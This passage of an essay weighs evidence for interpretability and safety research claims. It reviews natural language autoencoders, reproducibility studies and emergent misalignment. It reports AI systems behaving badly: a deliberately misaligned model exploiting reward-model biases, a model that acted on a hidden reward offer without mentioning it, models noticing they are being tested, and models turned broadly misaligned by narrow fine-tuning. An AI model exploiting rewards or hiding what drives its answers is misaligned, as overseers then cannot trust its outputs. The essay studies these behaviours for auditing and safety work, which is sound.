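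Other results of the same study are more encouraging. When the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every initial description, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Training therefore does remove content that carries no information about the activations. Qwen2.5-7B is also a weak model, and its NLA made far more false statements than Opus 4.6's, although its reconstruction score was higher (0.70 against 0.61).

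Another experiment suggests that the explanations can capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation) offered a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token. Odd answers became more common, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The NLA passes the test against a trivial method here, but the setting is fragile, as the researchers report that the model's original behavior doesn't seem to occur in the public version of Opus 4.6.

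### What the NLA receives

In the audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. When it wrote about "known reward model biases", the information may have come from the activations or from those weights. The sparse autoencoder in the comparison had no such knowledge in its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that in practice an auditor would also start from the model under investigation. That is a fair defense of the tool, but it doesn't show where the information came from. A good control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often it mentions the biases. The paper's main results don't include this control.

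Other researchers have partly answered this. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on four ordinary models to copies of those models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. The verbalizers had not learned the secret word in training, but they may have inferred it from the hints. In a similar test, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that explanations named the word most often at the start of the model's reply, before any hints appeared. An NLA can therefore read at least some hidden information from the activations.

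### Stronger baselines

In the audit, when the agent could search the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, text search alone worked well and NLAs didn't help. NLAs did help when the agent had no training data to search, or had so much that it tended to search in the wrong part.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure how often a model suspects that it is being tested. They mention two simpler ways to do this, asking the model afterward and training a linear probe, but they don't compare NLAs with either. They argue that a deceptive model might lie when asked. That is a good reason not to rely on asking alone, but it doesn't apply to a probe.

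Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder comparison in *Would this change your answer?* Their automated system looks for odd behavior in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

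The researchers then gave an AI agent such a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result was the same for agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, without success.

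The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behavior. So an NLA may describe what a model represents internally without revealing why the model acts as it does.

Three of this study's four authors had also worked on the NLA paper, which makes the negative result more convincing. The study also reexamined four case studies from that paper. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 had answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's explanations led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behavior alone. The NLA may still have been the quickest way to think of these causes, but the cases don't show that it was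 necessary.

The two results are compatible. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unusual content in a model's activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, and that this content stands out in the explanations. The causes of ordinary behavior are usually visible in the conversation, so an explanation that mentions them adds little.

### Sizes, measures and replications

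Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on three Claude models and several open ones, so the method works across a range of sizes. But the audit used only one misaligned model, and the choice of layer mattered. The output of an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model, so the 12 to 15% may not hold for other models.

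The method is also hard to apply to long texts. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take five million. To measure suspicion of being tested, the researchers therefore sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as showing suspicion if any of the 50 explanations indicated it. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

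These percentages depend on the number of samples. A grader that wrongly flags one explanation in 1,000 will flag about 5% of conversations with 50 samples each and 39% with 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and it passed three reasonable checks of this kind. The measure was higher for tests than for real use, it tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations toward or away from awareness of being tested.

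More training doesn't always make the explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B, using four designs with three random seeds each. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing how the model solved math problems and when a book was written, although the reconstruction score kept rising. The initial descriptions may also account for much of the method's success. On one classification test, reinforcement learning raised the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy only from 83% to 86%.

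Independent groups have reproduced the basic method. Slava Chalnev developed a closely related one at about the same time. The Qwen2.5-7B experiment reached a score of 0.70 with a fifth of the documents Anthropic had used to reach 0.75. The audit result is harder to check because outsiders can't get the weights of Haiku 3.5. On the present evidence, an NLA is a good source of ideas about a model, but its explanations need confirmation by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend using it this way.

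### How often results replicate

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports on Raff's attempts to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017. He didn't look at the authors' code, because it can contain steps that the paper leaves out. He succeeded with 162, or 64%. The 255 papers weren't a random sample of the field, because they were ones he had tried to implement himself.

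AI agents can now attempt such work on a much larger scale. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers.

| What the authors had released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

These figures are better evidence about the agents than about the papers. The agents gave up early, with failed attempts using only 29% of their computing budget on average. None of them used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If 80% of published results are reproducible and an agent reproduces half of those, a result still has a 67% chance of being reproducible after one failed attempt.

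Human experts often fail too. They scored 41% on an earlier benchmark of 20 papers, where the best agent at first scored 27%, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). Agents have made the most progress on rerunning code that already works, and Salunkhe and colleagues say that recent models have little room left to improve on one benchmark of this kind. The scientific side of replication remains harder for them, as *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) notes, because they have to work out details that the original paper omits.

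Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML, another large machine learning conference, over 19 days in the summer of 2026. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim it considered in 266, or 12%. In 23%, at least one claim turned out to be false or disputed. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed replication is limited evidence against a claim. Many tests were also small. The organizers offered each participant $20 worth of computing time, according to their guide, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*.

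Publishing such checks is becoming easier. *Position* (2025) called for machine learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced an official reproducibility track that includes replications by AI.

These percentages don't measure the share of claims that would shrink under all nine questions. Someone who reran Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm or the optimizer experiments would have gotten the published results. The problem was in the comparison, which a replication normally repeats.

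### What a passed check is worth

The nine cases in the first table can't provide that share either, since they were included because they shrank. They may also make the checklist look better than it is, because its questions come from known failures, so it's expected to detect them. A fair test would be to record answers to the questions for a random sample of new papers, then check two years later which claims had held up.

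Bayes' rule shows what such a test would need to measure. Call a method sound if it keeps at least half of its claimed advantage in a fair comparison. Suppose that 40 of 100 new methods are sound, and that sound methods pass a certain check 90% of the time and unsound ones 50%. Then 36 sound methods and 30 unsound ones pass, so a method that passes has a 55% chance of being sound (36 out of 66). Four sound methods and 30 unsound ones fail, so a method that fails has a 12% chance of being sound (4 out of 34).

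| Chance of being sound before the check | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 2% |
| 40% | 55% | 12% |
| 80% | 88% | 44% |

One passed check therefore changes the estimate only modestly, and someone who had strong reasons to trust a method should still take it seriously after it fails. The size of the change depends on how often sound and unsound methods each pass, and a list of failures doesn't show how often sound methods pass. If they passed only half the time, as unsound methods do, the check would not change the estimate at all.

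How much more evidence nine passes provide than one depends on how the checks are related. If all nine were independent and as informative as the one above, passing them all would raise a 40% chance to more than 99%. If an unsound method that passes one check always passes the rest, nine passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 55%. Authors who know the checklist can also design their papers to pass it, which would make a pass less informative.

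### A finding that held up

A strict reader could have rejected emergent misalignment, even though the finding is important. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated questions, while training it on matched control data did not. The finding was surprising, and the evidence had obvious weaknesses. Another language model judged the answers, and the usual test for the effect has only eight questions.

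Later researchers found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports also produced the effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears across model families, sizes and training methods, including one that changes the model in only a single direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes evidence that separately trained models develop similar patterns of activation, and that changing these patterns changes the behavior. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

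Some related claims have not held up as well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, then trained the model on good financial advice. 40 examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice hardly affected the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of bad advice brought the misalignment back. They also found no consistent link between the misbehavior and a sudden change in the model's weights that earlier work had described.

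Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than people had thought. They tested a single base model, and their results mainly weaken the claims about a quick cure and a sudden transition. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the misalignment broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the misalignment rate for the same answers varied widely with the judge or threshold, and in which the usual measure didn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The central finding, that narrow training can cause misbehavior well outside the subject of the training, has held up in repeated tests by different groups.

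How much evidence a reader should require depends on the decision. Suppose testing a new safety method takes two weeks and a sound method would save a team 50 weeks of work. The test is worthwhile if the method has more than a 4% chance of being sound, so even a method whose chance has dropped to 12% after a failed check is worth testing. But suppose a company wants to release a model because the method found nothing wrong, and a mistaken release would do 100 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. The method would then need more than a 99% chance of being sound. In the example, passing nine checks raises the chance to that level only if the checks are independent.
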